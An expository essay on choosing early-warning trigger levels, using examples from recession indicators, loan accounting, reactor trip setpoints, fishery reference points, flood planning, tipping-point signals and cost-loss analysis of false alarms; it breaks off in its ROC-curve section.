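# Setting early-warning thresholds: how far ahead of the loss a trigger should act, and on which measure

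## What a trigger is, and what makes a measure leading or lagging

An early-warning trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts a stated action when a measured quantity crosses a stated level. A nuclear plant's protection system shuts the reactor down when pressure or temperature leaves its permitted range. In structured finance, where investors buy notes backed by a pool of loans, the contract diverts cash to the senior noteholders when the pool weakens. Health agencies raise epidemic alerts based on case counts, bank supervisors restrict dividends when capital runs low, and several AI developers have tied safeguards to the appearance of dangerous capabilities in their models. In each case the aim is to act before a loss that is impossible to undo, or much harder to undo than to prevent. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the level, because a trigger set too close to the loss acts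 too late to help, while one set too far from it repeatedly starts the action when it isn't needed.

### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger needs four parts: a measure, a trigger level (the value at which the action starts), the action, and a release rule for ending the action. *Trigger mechanism*, a glossary entry from the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data, mentions only a criterion set beforehand and the actions that follow once conditions meet it.

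Economic policy offers an unusually complete example of a trigger. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, proposed that the government send every adult a lump sum early in a recession. Her measure was the rise in the three-month average of the national unemployment rate above its lowest value in the previous 12 months, and the trigger level was 0.50 percentage points. The action was a round of payments worth 0.7% of GDP. Her release conditions allowed a second year of payments only if unemployment had risen by at least 2.0 points. Payments would shrink after unemployment peaked and stop once the rate came back within 2.0 points of its starting level. The payments remained a proposal, but forecasters adopted the measure and trigger level as a recession indicator, the "Sahm rule".

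Actions come in three strengths. An alert informs somebody, who then decides. A redirection keeps the system running but moves its resources, and a halt stops it. Sahm proposed her trigger in two of these strengths, either to start payments automatically or only to prompt a vote in Congress. Relief agencies often combine them. In the scheme that the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, recommends for droughts and floods, staff begin preparing when indicators leave their normal range and carry out the planned relief only when the forecast reaches a higher, agreed threshold. The Anticipation Hub's *What Is Anticipatory Action?* adds that the partners should agree beforehand on who does what and on the level that releases the money. A wrong alert does little harm and a wrong halt may do a lot, so it makes sense to set the alert at the lower level.

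### The limit, and the time before it

If ice splits a water pipe in an unheated loft, warming the loft melts the ice but does not mend the pipe. In general, when a loss is irreversible, the measure can return to normal while the damage remains. The limit is the state of the system beyond which nobody can prevent or reverse the loss. For the pipe, the limit can be taken as 0°C.

The margin is the distance between the trigger level and the limit. A frost thermostat that switches the heating on at 5°C to keep a pipe from reaching 0°C has a margin of five degrees. The lead time is how long the system would take to reach the limit without action after the trigger fires. If the loft cools by one degree an hour, the lead time is five hours. The response time, which must be shorter than the lead time, is how long it takes for the thermostat to sense the cold, the boiler to light, and enough heat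 to reach the pipe that the temperature stops falling. The pipe survives if this takes two hours, but not if the boiler is broken and the plumber can't come until morning.

Government aid can take months to reach households after it is approved. Congress enacted tax rebates on 13 February 2008, but the tax authority estimated that it would need 60 days just to program its systems, and households got the money between May and July. A large part of Sahm's case for a trigger was that officials could do this work before a recession and so respond faster.

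Her example also lacks a sharp limit. In Axios' *Why higher U.S. unemployment is a worry* (2023), the economic analyst Skanda Amarnath warned that unemployment tends to snowball past a certain point, leaving policymakers trying to catch up, but he gave no figure for that point. When the limit is a zone like this, the margin is uncertain at both ends.

### Leading or lagging depends on the loss

A leading measure moves before the loss that people use it to predict. A lagging measure records the loss, or the damage behind it, once either has begun. The same measure can be leading or lagging, depending on whose loss you consider.

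A shopkeeper with a bank loan sees her sales fall, runs down her savings, and then misses a payment. Some months later the bank records a default and sells the collateral for less than she owes. If the loan is in a pool, the shortfall reaches the junior noteholders first and the senior ones last, if at all. The default lags the shopkeeper's trouble by months but leads the noteholders' losses. A coverage test, the structured-finance trigger that compares assets or income with the debt they must support, can therefore react late to borrowers' trouble and still warn senior investors before they lose money.

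IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for loan losses, follows the same sequence. IFRS Community's *Impairment of Financial Assets (IFRS 9)* explains that a significant increase in credit risk usually comes before default, and that a lender must presume default once a payment is 90 days late unless it has good evidence for a later date. The standard's text, published by the IFRS Foundation, also includes a presumption that credit risk has increased significantly once a payment is 30 days late. Both counts lag the borrower's difficulties, although the 30-day count leads the default.

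Unemployment can also be lagging or leading, depending on what it is compared with. Sahm conceded that it lags the business cycle, usually peaking after a recession has ended, and that it gives little advance warning. But its first half-point rise is an early sign of further job losses. That rise doesn't indicate how many jobs will be lost. Unemployment rose by similar amounts going into the recessions of 2001 and 2008–9, but then rose more than twice as far in the later one.

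### Why late measures are usually surer

A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) officially dates US recessions, so we can check what is gained by waiting for a later signal. One widely reported early signal is based on the leading index of The Conference Board, a business research group. The index combines ten series, such as building permits, share prices and first claims for unemployment benefit. According to The Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024), it turns around seven months before the economy does. It signals a recession when most of the ten components are weakening and the index has fallen by more than 4.4% over six months. That signal appeared in the summer of 2022, and Reuters (2024) reported its withdrawal in February 2024, when no recession had begun. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm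 Rule Trigger* (2024) records GDP growth from the third quarter of 2022 onwards.

Sahm's trigger would have fired, on average, within three months of the start of the six recessions she examined, so it gives up the seven months' notice and fires after the recession has begun. The NBER's dating committee takes longer because it waits until it has enough data to avoid major revisions, often many months after the peak, according to its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008). In that announcement, the committee gave November 2001 as the start of the latest expansion. The expansion had ended the month before, but the committee did not place the peak in December 2007 until its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008). Sahm's trigger would have fired in April 2008, about eight months before the committee announced the peak.

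Later signals are more reliable for two reasons. Thousands of decisions by people who may still change course come between a fall in building permits and a recession, whereas few such steps separate a recession from the resulting fall in employment. Waiting also lets random variation average out, which is why Sahm used a three-month average despite the delay it adds. Moving the threshold on a single measure involves a similar trade-off between early warning and reliability. When Sahm's indicator stood at 0.33 in late 2023, Axios cited research by Ryan Nunn, Jana Parsons and Jay Shambaugh that put the historical odds that a recession was under way or soon to come at 40% for readings in that range. At 0.50 the indicator had a far stronger record.

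A reading above the trigger level does not always mean a recession, though. The *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator (SAHMREALTIME)*, the data series built on her rule, rose from 0.30 in March 2024 to 0.53 in July, past the trigger level. Sahm told Fortune (2024) that this time might be different, because people leaving the labour force and then immigrants joining it can move the unemployment rate without a recession. Her explanation covers only part of the rise, since the Congressional Research Service attributed around a third of the past year's increase in unemployment to people entering or re-entering the workforce and almost two-thirds to people who had lost jobs.

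Unemployment rose from 4.3% in July 2024 to 4.6% in November 2025, according to Mint's *How to interpret the pain at the edge of America’s labour market*. The article also describes a variant of the rule that uses the jobless rates of black Americans and of people aged 16 to 24, and that crossed its threshold in August 2025. In the past few recessions, except the pandemic one, the variant crossed its threshold a month or two before the standard rule. But both the rule and the variant now appear to have given false alarms. In RISMedia's *Forward-Looking Indicators Stay Flat in September* (2026), a Conference Board economist described the economy as still growing, and Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) put November's unemployment rate at 4%.

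### Two meanings of "calibrating against a lagging indicator"

The phrase covers two jobs that are easy to confuse. One is tuning an early signal on recorded outcomes. The analyst checks what the signal was doing before each past loss and picks the level that would best have separated those periods from ordinary ones. Here the lagging measure is used only to choose that level and never sets off the trigger.

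The other job is deciding how far a lagging measure should move before it fires the trigger, such as 30 or 90 days of missed payments. A badly tuned early signal fails to predict the loss, whereas a lagging measure may be accurate and still leave no time to do anything about it.

Setting the threshold for Sahm's rule involves both tuning on outcomes and deciding where on a measure to act. Checking 0.50 against the dates of past recessions is tuning on outcomes. Choosing between 0.33 and 0.50 on unemployment, which Sahm admits is a late measure, is deciding where to act. Using the figures available at the time, Sahm found that since 1970 a rise of 0.50 had occurred only during recessions or soon after them. However, the Congressional Research Service counts a November 1976 trigger with no recession during or after it. It also cautions that the rule rests on a historical pattern in a small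 sample, with no theory behind it. The sample since 1960 is nine recessions.

### When the outcomes are missing

Some triggers are meant to warn of a loss that has never happened, so there are no past cases to test them against. A record without losses is also weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. If a loss had a 9.5% chance of occurring each year, independently of other years, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 30 years. Such a record also has no readings from the run-up to a loss, so the analyst cannot tell what a warning would have looked like. Designers instead use near misses, physical models, experiments or similar systems elsewhere, and then have to argue that these resemble the loss in question.

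Hospitals, by contrast, record plenty of outcomes, but treatment by their own staff has altered them. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to compare haemoglobin level and age as predictors of death within 24 hours. Low haemoglobin can point to a haemorrhage, which kills quickly, yet haemoglobin level predicted death no better than chance, and age did far better. The paper's explanation is that doctors can treat the causes of low haemoglobin but cannot treat age. A measure that leads to effective treatment therefore loses its link with death in the records.

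Successful treatment can make an alarm look less accurate than it is. Suppose an alarm fires for 100 patients, of whom 40 would die untreated, and treatment saves 30 of the 40. The records show 100 alarms and 10 deaths, so 90 alarms look false. Only 60 were, since a false alarm is one that no loss would have followed even without action. An analyst who retunes the alarm on these records will make it less sensitive, and later patients will wait longer for treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the models linked to the most successful treatments may show the worst accuracy once in use.

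They also describe the reverse. For example, doctors might withhold an artificial lung from patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with a predicted 9% chance goes without it and dies. A model retrained on such deaths would then predict a zero chance of survival for the next similar patient.

When an alarm sounds and no loss follows, its owner can't assume that the alarm prevented one. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite two randomised trials of alerts for kidney injury in which doctors changed their treatment but patients did no better. In one of them, mortality at non-teaching hospitals was 15.6% with the alerts and 8.6% without. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* reports that several studies confirmed that NEWS, a British score for spotting deterioration on hospital wards, predicts cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care and death, but that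 trials and reviews have found no clear benefit to patients.

Randomised trials can distinguish a prevented loss from a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to work with or without a model, but admit that such trials are expensive, take years and may be unethical. A trial like this is hardly possible for a national economy. If Sahm's payments had been in force and had prevented a recession, the record would have looked much like that of November 1976.

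### What a probability adds

Forecasters use "calibration" in a narrower sense. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* separates this from discrimination, a model's ability to tell the patients who die from those who survive. A model can rank patients well and still overstate everybody's risk. The review also warns against judging calibration by a single average. In a Polish registry, deaths were 93% of the number that a standard severity score predicted, but the score could still have made large errors in opposite directions for the mildly and the gravely ill.

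Calibration in this sense supplies a number on which someone can set a trigger, but it doesn't determine the level. PreventionWeb's *Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action* describes relief triggers that pair a danger level for the hazard with a probability threshold. An agency might release funds when the forecast gives at least a 60% chance that a river will pass its flood mark. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the agency knows that about four in ten releases made at exactly 60% would not be followed by a flood. Whether 60% is the right threshold depends on how bad a wasted delivery is compared with a flood nobody prepared for. A badly calibrated forecast is still usable if its errors are steady. If floods follow 60% of the forecasts that gave them a 40% chance, an agency that wants to act at a real 60% chance can set its threshold at 40%.

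Whoever sets a trigger has to decide how early it should fire, how sure they need to be by then, and which measure to use. They also have to ask who can influence that measure. No single employer can push the US unemployment rate past Sahm's level, but a lender has much more influence over its own count of defaults. IFRS 9 does not define default and requires each lender to apply the definition it already uses to manage credit risk, subject to the 90-day presumption. If a trigger on defaults would cost that lender money, it has a reason to look for evidence that supports a later default date.

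## How far before the limit a trigger must sit

How early a trigger should fire depends largely on how far the measure will move while people are still responding. Suppose the measure rises by 4 units a week and the response takes 6 weeks to take effect. The measure will rise another 24 units in that time, so if the limit is 100, the trigger has to fire by the time the true value reaches 76.

Nobody sees the true value, though, only a reading of it. If the readings have a standard error of 5, a true 76 will quite often show up as 72 or 70, and a trigger set at 76 would stay silent. The trigger level has to come down again to allow for this:

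trigger level = limit − (speed of approach × response time) − allowance for measurement error

The size of the allowance depends on how often the designer can accept a late firing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of readings lie above a point 1.645 standard errors below the true value. Here that distance is 1.645 × 5, or about 8.2, so the trigger level is 100 − 24 − 8.2, or about 68. When the true value reaches 76, a reading then has a 95% chance of setting off the trigger. But the trigger often fires sooner than it needs to. At a true value of 68, a reading has a 50% chance of setting it off, although the limit is still eight weeks away and the response takes only six.

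The speed in this formula has to be the speed during the response, which may be faster than any in the record. The response time has to include the wait for the next reading. If readings come every four weeks and the six-week response starts only when one arrives, the worst case is ten weeks and the trigger level falls to about 52.

The speed is also an estimate, and a standard error of 1 unit a week becomes 6 units over six weeks. If that error is independent of the error in the reading, the combined standard error is the square root of 5² + 6², or 7.8. The allowance then grows to 12.8, and the trigger level drops to about 63.

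### When growth compounds

Early in an epidemic, infections tend to multiply by a constant factor each week instead of rising by a constant amount. The distance that the measure covers during the response then depends on how many times it doubles:

trigger level = limit ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If the measure doubles every four weeks, it will double one and a half times during a six-week response, so the trigger must be set near 35 to protect a limit of 100. If it doubles every two weeks, it will double three times during the response, and the trigger must be set at 12.5. Neither figure includes a margin for error yet.

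The straight-line formula would trigger action much too late here. When the measure doubles every four weeks, its speed at any moment is about 17% of its current value per week, which compounds to 19% over a full week. Extending that speed in a straight line for six weeks gives a trigger level of 49, but a measure that starts at 49 and keeps compounding will reach about 139 by the time the action takes effect.

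A faster response lets the trigger sit closer to the limit. If the measure doubles every two weeks, cutting the response time from six weeks to four raises the trigger level from 12.5 to 25, so the system can run at twice the level before anyone has to intervene. That is a good reason to prepare the action in advance, as Sahm wanted the tax authorities to do.

### Reactor trips

Nuclear engineers apply the same rule in two stages, one to allow for changes in plant conditions and the other for instrument error. They call the trigger level a "setpoint" and the automatic shutdown a "trip". US regulations require a setting at which automatic action "will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (Regulatory Guide 1.105, 2021) endorses an industry standard, ISA-67.04.01, as an acceptable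 way to choose that setting.

The safety limit is a bound on an important variable, such as coolant pressure, that protects the physical barriers containing the radioactive material. Engineers simulate the faults that could push the variable towards this limit. In each simulation, the protective action starts when the variable reaches a chosen value, the analytical limit, and the engineers must show that the plant then stays within the safety limit. The gap between the two limits must therefore be large enough to cover how far the variable can still move towards the safety limit during the response.

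That response takes seconds. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which covers a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor, defines the delay to trip as the time from when conditions call for a trip until the control rods come free and begin to fall. With the coolant pumps running, the analysts assume that the rods then take 2.47 seconds to cover about 85% of their travel, a deliberately slow figure. For a different reactor, the NRC's *Reactor Protective Instrumentation Response Times* allows 1.15 seconds for the high-pressure signal and 0.58 seconds for the low-coolant-flow signal. The AP1000 analysts also start many simulations at 2% above the core's rated power to cover measurement error, although the instruments would support an allowance of 1%.

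The second stage accounts for instrument uncertainty. The trip setpoint must be separated from the analytical limit by the total uncertainty of the measuring channel, which includes errors in the sensor, the electronics and the test equipment, as well as drift between calibrations. Under the standard, each random error needs a "95/95" estimate. Engineers have only a sample of past errors, so they choose a band wide enough to be 95% confident that it holds at least 95% of all such errors. A smaller sample requires a wider band. If engineers knew the true spread of a normally distributed error, the band would extend 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average, but with only ten observations it extends about 3.4, according to standard statistical tables. Where there are too few data even for that, the standard requires a bounding value with a documented justification.

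Independent random errors partly cancel, so engineers may combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 3 and 4 then combine to 5. A bias that always pushes the same way doesn't cancel, so engineers add it in full.

The NRC staff explained the reasoning more fully in an earlier draft of the guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), which was not a final position. They distinguished the setpoint, which is a fixed number, from the value at which the channel trips, which varies because of measurement error. About 5% of errors fall outside the band, but half of those make the reactor trip too early, so the chance that error will carry the trip past the analytical limit is at most 2.5%. Applying the same standard to the opening example would mean multiplying the standard error by 1.96 instead of 1.645, which would lower the trigger level from 68 to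 66. The 2.5% covers only measurement error, and broken equipment or faulty software would add to it.

Sometimes the full margin puts the setpoint so close to normal operation that the reactor would trip needlessly. The draft recommended buying better instruments or calibrating them more often, and strongly advised against shrinking the margin. This seems right, because a smaller margin prevents needless trips but causes more late ones, while a better instrument can reduce both.

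For example, under one reactor's operating rules in the NRC's *Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, the reactor trips when its instruments indicate 109.0% of full power. Because of calibration and measurement errors, the true power could be as high as 112% at that moment, so the safety analysis uses the higher figure. The trip is based on neutron flux because some power surges are too fast for temperature and pressure instruments to catch.

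A second trip at the same reactor has a setpoint that moves with the power level. Between 19.1% and 100% of rated power, the setpoint can be no more than 10 percentage points above the indicated power. Operators have to raise it by hand as they increase power, and it falls automatically when power falls. A surge that begins at 50% therefore causes a trip at 60% or below, well below the fixed setpoint.

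### Checking that the trigger has not moved

A channel's real trip point can drift away from its setting over months of service. The 2021 guide describes a long-running argument over how much drift to allow for. Suppose the manufacturer quotes drift of 0.25% per six months and the plant calibrates every 24 months. Adding the four periods gives 1%, while combining them as independent random errors gives 0.5%. The 2014 draft favored simple addition, which is safer because the errors don't cancel if an instrument drifts steadily in one direction.

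At each periodic test, technicians measure the channel's trip point before adjusting anything and compare it with the setting they left at the last test. If the trip point has moved further than expected, they must determine whether the channel is working properly before returning it to service. This applies even when the shift is in the safe direction, because an unexplained shift may mean that the instrument is failing or that the original error estimates were wrong. In the draft, the staff wanted a tolerance that would contain 95% of the changes seen in healthy channels, so about one healthy channel in twenty would fail the test.

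An engineer setting the margin should therefore err towards overestimating the uncertainty, because underestimating it puts the setpoint too close to the limit. In the drift test, underestimating it is safer, because a generous tolerance would hide a failing instrument. These checks came from experience. The NRC reports that poor allowances for drift and changing conditions caused operational problems, and that some setpoints may have let plants run outside their licensed values.

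### Fish stocks

For a fish stock, the limit is a minimum spawning-stock biomass, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, and the trigger is set above it. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on catches in the north-east Atlantic, calls the limit Blim and the trigger Bpa, where "pa" stands for precautionary approach. Piet and Rice (2004) describe Bpa as the level at and above which there is a low probability that the true spawning stock is small enough to impair productivity.

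Magnusson, in *Bpa from Blim*, the documentation for a software tool, gives the formula from ICES's technical guidelines of 2017:

Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the spawning stock in the latest year of the assessment. This formula uses multiplication instead of the earlier formula's subtraction because errors in counting fish tend to be proportional to the size of the stock. The 1.645 has the same meaning as before, so if the estimated stock is at Bpa, scientists can be about 95% sure that the true stock is above Blim.

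If Blim is 100,000 tonnes and σ is 0.2, roughly a 20% error, then Bpa is 100,000 × exp(0.329), or about 139,000 tonnes. Doubling σ to 0.4 raises Bpa to 193,000 tonnes. For Norwegian spring-spawning herring, the management strategy agreed in 1999 had a Blim of 2.5 million tonnes and a Bpa of 5 million. If measurement error alone explained that gap, σ would be about 0.42.

A proportional allowance also suits compounding growth. With a σ of 0.2, the trigger level of 35 in the four-week doubling example would fall to about 25.

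The ICES formula has no term for speed or response time. According to Piet and Rice, the reference points take account of stock dynamics as well as uncertainty, but in this formula the dynamics can enter only through Blim. The trigger can therefore act too late if the stock is shrinking quickly. Suppose the stock loses 15% a year and a cut in quotas takes two years to stop the decline. To keep it above 100,000 tonnes with the same allowance for error, managers would need to act at about 192,000 tonnes instead of 139,000.

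### Northern cod and the biased measure

An allowance for random error does not protect against a measure that is wrong in the same direction every year. In the 1980s, scientists assessing the cod off Newfoundland and Labrador relied partly on commercial trawlers' catch rates (the catch from a given amount of fishing), which they assumed would fall as the stock shrank. George Rose and David Kulka, in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (1999), showed that catch rates rose while the stock declined, because the remaining cod had crowded into a smaller area where trawlers kept finding dense schools. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, putting some 30,000 people out of work, and did not end the commercial moratorium until 2024.

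The ICES formula would not have prevented this if the biomass estimate had come from those catch rates. Suppose the catch rates had led scientists to estimate twice the true stock. With the limit (Blim) at 100,000 tonnes and the trigger (Bpa) at 139,000, the estimate would have fallen to the trigger only when the true stock was about 70,000 tonnes, well below the limit.

More data of the same kind would have made the trigger fire later. If extra catch records had cut σ from 0.2 to 0.1, Bpa would have fallen to 118,000 tonnes and the trigger would have fired at a true stock of 59,000. Extra records reduce the statistical error but not the bias, and the formula accounts only for the statistical error.

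A second measure that doesn't share the fault helps. Reactor technicians have their test equipment, and the cod fishery had government research surveys, which trawled at randomly chosen stations and so did not follow the fish into the last areas where they were plentiful. The surveys varied a lot from year to year, which made them easy to discount beside the steadier catch rates. A designer who looks only at σ will tend to prefer the steadier measure, which was the wrong choice for the cod.

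### Defences that take decades to build

Flood defences take so long to put in place that planners often work with dates. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (2018), Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out an approach for the Dutch Delta Programme, the national plan for flood protection and fresh water. Planners work out the conditions in which the present defence would no longer meet its objectives, and estimate when those conditions will arrive. They then subtract the time needed to decide on, plan and build the next measure, which gives the latest date for a decision.

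The date is only as accurate as the forecast of how fast the sea will rise. A sea wall might, for example, meet its standard until the sea has risen by another 50 cm, and its replacement might take 20 years to plan and build.

| Rate of rise | Wall falls short after | Latest decision | Rise by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 100 years | year 80 | 40 cm |
| 10 mm a year | 50 years | year 30 | 30 cm |
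| 20 mm a year | 25 years | year 5 | 10 cm |

A trigger fixed at 30 cm of rise would be ten years late if the rate turned out to be 20 mm a year, because the sea would rise the remaining 20 cm in only ten years. Planners could protect themselves by assuming the fastest plausible rate, but if the sea then rose at 5 mm a year they would start building sixty years too soon. They could also make the trigger depend on the rate as well as the level, but an acceleration takes years to distinguish from natural variation in sea level, and those years count towards the response time.

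Preparing early is often the cheapest way to add margin. If planners reserve the land and finish the design in advance, leaving only 12 years of building, the trigger level for a rate of 10 mm a year moves from 30 cm to 38 cm. This gives them eight more years to find out whether they need the new wall.

### When nobody knows where the limit is

All these calculations start from an estimate of the limit. For many lakes, forests and parts of the climate system, nobody can say how much more stress would tip them into a different state, so researchers have looked for signs of an approaching tipping point in how the system behaves. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviews two decades of this work. Most of the signals depend on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small shocks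 as it nears a tipping point.

They picture the system as a ball in a well. Far from the tipping point, the sides are steep and the ball soon rolls back after a push. As the tipping point approaches, the well grows shallower and the ball takes longer to return after the same push. At the tipping point, no force returns the ball.

In a simple model of how this affects the data, each reading's distance from normal is a fraction *a* of the previous distance, plus a new random shock. The fraction *a* is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each reading and the one before it, and it approaches 1 as the tipping point nears. The variance of the readings is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*². When *a* is 0.5, half of any disturbance has gone by the next reading, and the variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks. When *a* is 0.9, a disturbance takes between six and seven readings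 to halve, and the variance is 5.3 times that of the shocks.

Analysts can therefore watch for rising autocorrelation and rising variance without knowing where the tipping point is. Variance is the weaker evidence because it also rises when outside shocks get bigger. Autocorrelation can mislead too. The Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) gives the example of social media messages, which may become more correlated because a holiday is coming. Some transitions give little or no warning, particularly when one large shock pushes the system out of a state that was still fairly stable. Both signals can also precede smooth changes that involve no tipping point.

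The signals also take time to compute. An analyst calculates autocorrelation over a moving window of readings, and a window long enough to give a steady figure includes old readings from when the system was healthier. More frequent measurement fills the window sooner. In research on food crises that Global Tipping Points cites, warnings were most accurate with soil-moisture readings taken every 3.5 days and less accurate with longer gaps between readings.

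### Why the warning shrinks when the driver speeds up

Suppose autocorrelation becomes noticeably high when the stress on a system is 10 units short of the tipping point. If the stress grows by 1 unit a week, the analyst has ten weeks to act. If it grows by 5 units a week, the analyst has two weeks to act and a fifth as many readings in which to notice the change.

Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, tested this in a laboratory, using a metre-long duct in which air flowed through an electrically heated wire mesh. When they raised the heating in small steps and let the air settle each time, the duct stayed quiet up to about 600 watts, then broke into loud, self-sustaining oscillations of a kind that can damage gas turbines and rocket engines. They then raised the voltage continuously, at a different constant rate in each run, and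 measured how long before the oscillations each signal gave its warning.

Autocorrelation and the Hurst exponent, which measures how long past fluctuations influence later ones, both rose well before the oscillations began. Variance rose only just before they began, too late to be much use. The warning time from the first two measures shrank as the voltage rose faster, following an inverse power law. The researchers concluded that at very fast rates it might be too short for any control action.

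Faster heating also delayed the oscillations. At 120 millivolts a second, the duct stayed quiet until the power was about 470 watts past the point where it became unstable in the slow experiment. Calm readings are therefore not proof of a remaining margin, since here the system had crossed its threshold but hadn't reacted yet. Pavithran and Sujith caution that highly turbulent systems may behave differently, because their own fluctuations can push them out of the unstable quiet state sooner.

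Whether a warning comes in time also depends on how fast people can reverse the driver. Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock examined this in *Turning back from the brink* (2009), using a model of a lake fishery that could collapse because of angling or shoreline development. Managers can cut angling quickly, but they can only gradually reverse shoreline development, which destroys the habitat where young fish shelter. In the model, managers could avert a collapse caused by angling even after the shift was under way, but they had to act on shoreline development well before the shift began.

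In the model, the warning signals rose sharply only after the shift had started, often too late to stop it. A manager who waited for that rise could save the lake from too much fishing but probably not from too much building. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock wanted researchers to define critical levels for the signals rather than just detect increases, and they suggested a new indicator for this. They also called for policy processes that would let society respond faster to warnings.

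## Weighing false alarms, missed warnings and delay

Acting on a weaker warning would have given the lake's managers more time, but they would also have restricted anglers and builders in some years when the lake was in no danger. Whether acting earlier is worthwhile depends on how likely the loss is, how much harm the restrictions do and how much of the loss they can still prevent.

### The cost–loss rule

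Suppose a fruit grower can cover her trees for £500 on a night when frost would destroy £10,000 worth of blossom. If the covers protect the blossom completely, she should use them whenever the chance of frost is above 5%, because the expected damage is then more than £500. In general, an action that costs C and fully prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. Richardson uses this model in *Predictability and economic value* to show how a probability forecast can guide a yes-or-no decision, though he concedes that it has obvious limitations.

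Most actions prevent only part of the loss. If an action prevents a fraction e, it is worth taking when the probability exceeds C/(eL). Covers that go on in the early evening might save 90% of the blossom, which puts the grower's threshold at 5.6%. If she starts at midnight and the same £500 saves only 25%, her threshold rises to 20%. Once the covers would save less than 5%, they aren't worth using even if frost is certain.

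A later signal therefore has to be more certain than an early one to justify the same action. Later signals usually are more certain, so waiting is worthwhile only if the added certainty makes up for the action's lost effectiveness. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* describes this dilemma for flood planners, who can act on a forecast of limited quality or wait until only less effective actions are left.

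### An alarm that is usually wrong

If frost comes on 200 of 10,000 spring nights, the base rate is 2%. An alarm that sounds before 80% of the frosts and on 10% of the other nights gives 160 correct warnings and 980 false ones. The chance of frost after an alarm is therefore 160 in 1,140, or 14%.

The grower should still act on the alarm, since a 14% chance of frost is well above her 5% threshold. If the covers protect completely, following every alarm costs £970,000 over the 10,000 nights, with £570,000 going on covers and £400,000 lost to the 40 frosts that the alarm missed. Never covering the trees would cost £2 million, and covering them every night would cost £5 million.

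"False-alarm rate" can mean either the share of frost-free nights on which the alarm sounds, here 10%, or the share of alarms that are false, here 86%. The second is much higher because frost-free nights are 49 times as common as frosts. From here on, the false-alarm rate means the share of loss-free periods in which the alarm sounds.

Delay can also be costly on the same nights. If the early alarm lets the grower save 90% of the blossom, acting whenever it sounds leaves her £870,000 better off than doing nothing. A midnight alarm that catches every frost and gives no false alarms, but leaves time to save only 25%, would gain her £400,000, less than half as much.

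This alarm is useful only to people whose action costs between 0.45% and 14% of the loss. People with higher costs should ignore it, and those with lower costs should act every night, because the chance of frost is 0.45% even when the alarm is silent. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, describes a measure of forecast value that compares a user's saving with the saving from a perfect forecast. The value is highest for users whose C/L equals the base rate, where it equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For this alarm the peak is 70%, at a C/L of 2%. For the grower, whose C/L is 5%, the value is 54%.

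These are long-run averages, and a user may not run the system long enough to see them. There is a 22% chance that the first ten alarms will all be false. *Playing the long game*, which covers relief triggers based on seasonal forecasts, warns that over its first few uses, a system with high average value can cost more than having no forecast. A relief agency that judged its trigger by those early uses might abandon a good one.

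False alarms may also make people stop acting on warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q, the probability that anyone acts on a warning, so the expected cost of a warning becomes qC + (1 − q)pL. A fixed q shrinks the benefit of warning but does not change the probability above which a warning is worthwhile. But if false alarms lower q, a stricter alarm can be the better choice. Suppose false alarms have cut compliance with the frost alarm to 50%, which raises its cost from £970,000 to £1,485,000. An alarm that catches only 60% of frosts, but sounds on just 1% of other nights and keeps 90% compliance, would cost about £1,018,000.

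An estimate of C should therefore include more than the price of the covers. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* treats the harm from acting in vain as significant for relief agencies and compares two ways of choosing a trigger. An agency can choose the most cost-effective trigger, or one that reduces the loss to an acceptable level. The second approach may suit an agency that cannot put a defensible price on the lives or livelihoods at risk, but the agency still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

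### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

Most alarms have an adjustable trigger level. If a measure rises towards the loss, lowering its trigger level catches more losses but also produces more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible level. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the alarm never sounds, to the top right, where it always does. A useless measure gives a straight diagonal between them. The better the measure, the closer the curve bends towards the top left corner, where the alarm would catch every loss without a false alarm.

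The area under the curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect measure. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen reading from before a loss looks more alarming than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The AUC helps to compare measures but does not identify a trigger level, which depends on the costs and the base rate. With p as the base rate, the best point on a smoothly bending curve is where its slope equals:

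(1 − p)/p × C/(eL − C)

The first factor is the number of loss-free periods for each loss. The second is the cost of a false alarm divided by the net gain from a correct one. With complete protection, the grower's slope is 49 × 500/9,500, or about 2.6, so each extra percentage point of false alarms must bring at least 2.6 extra points of detection.

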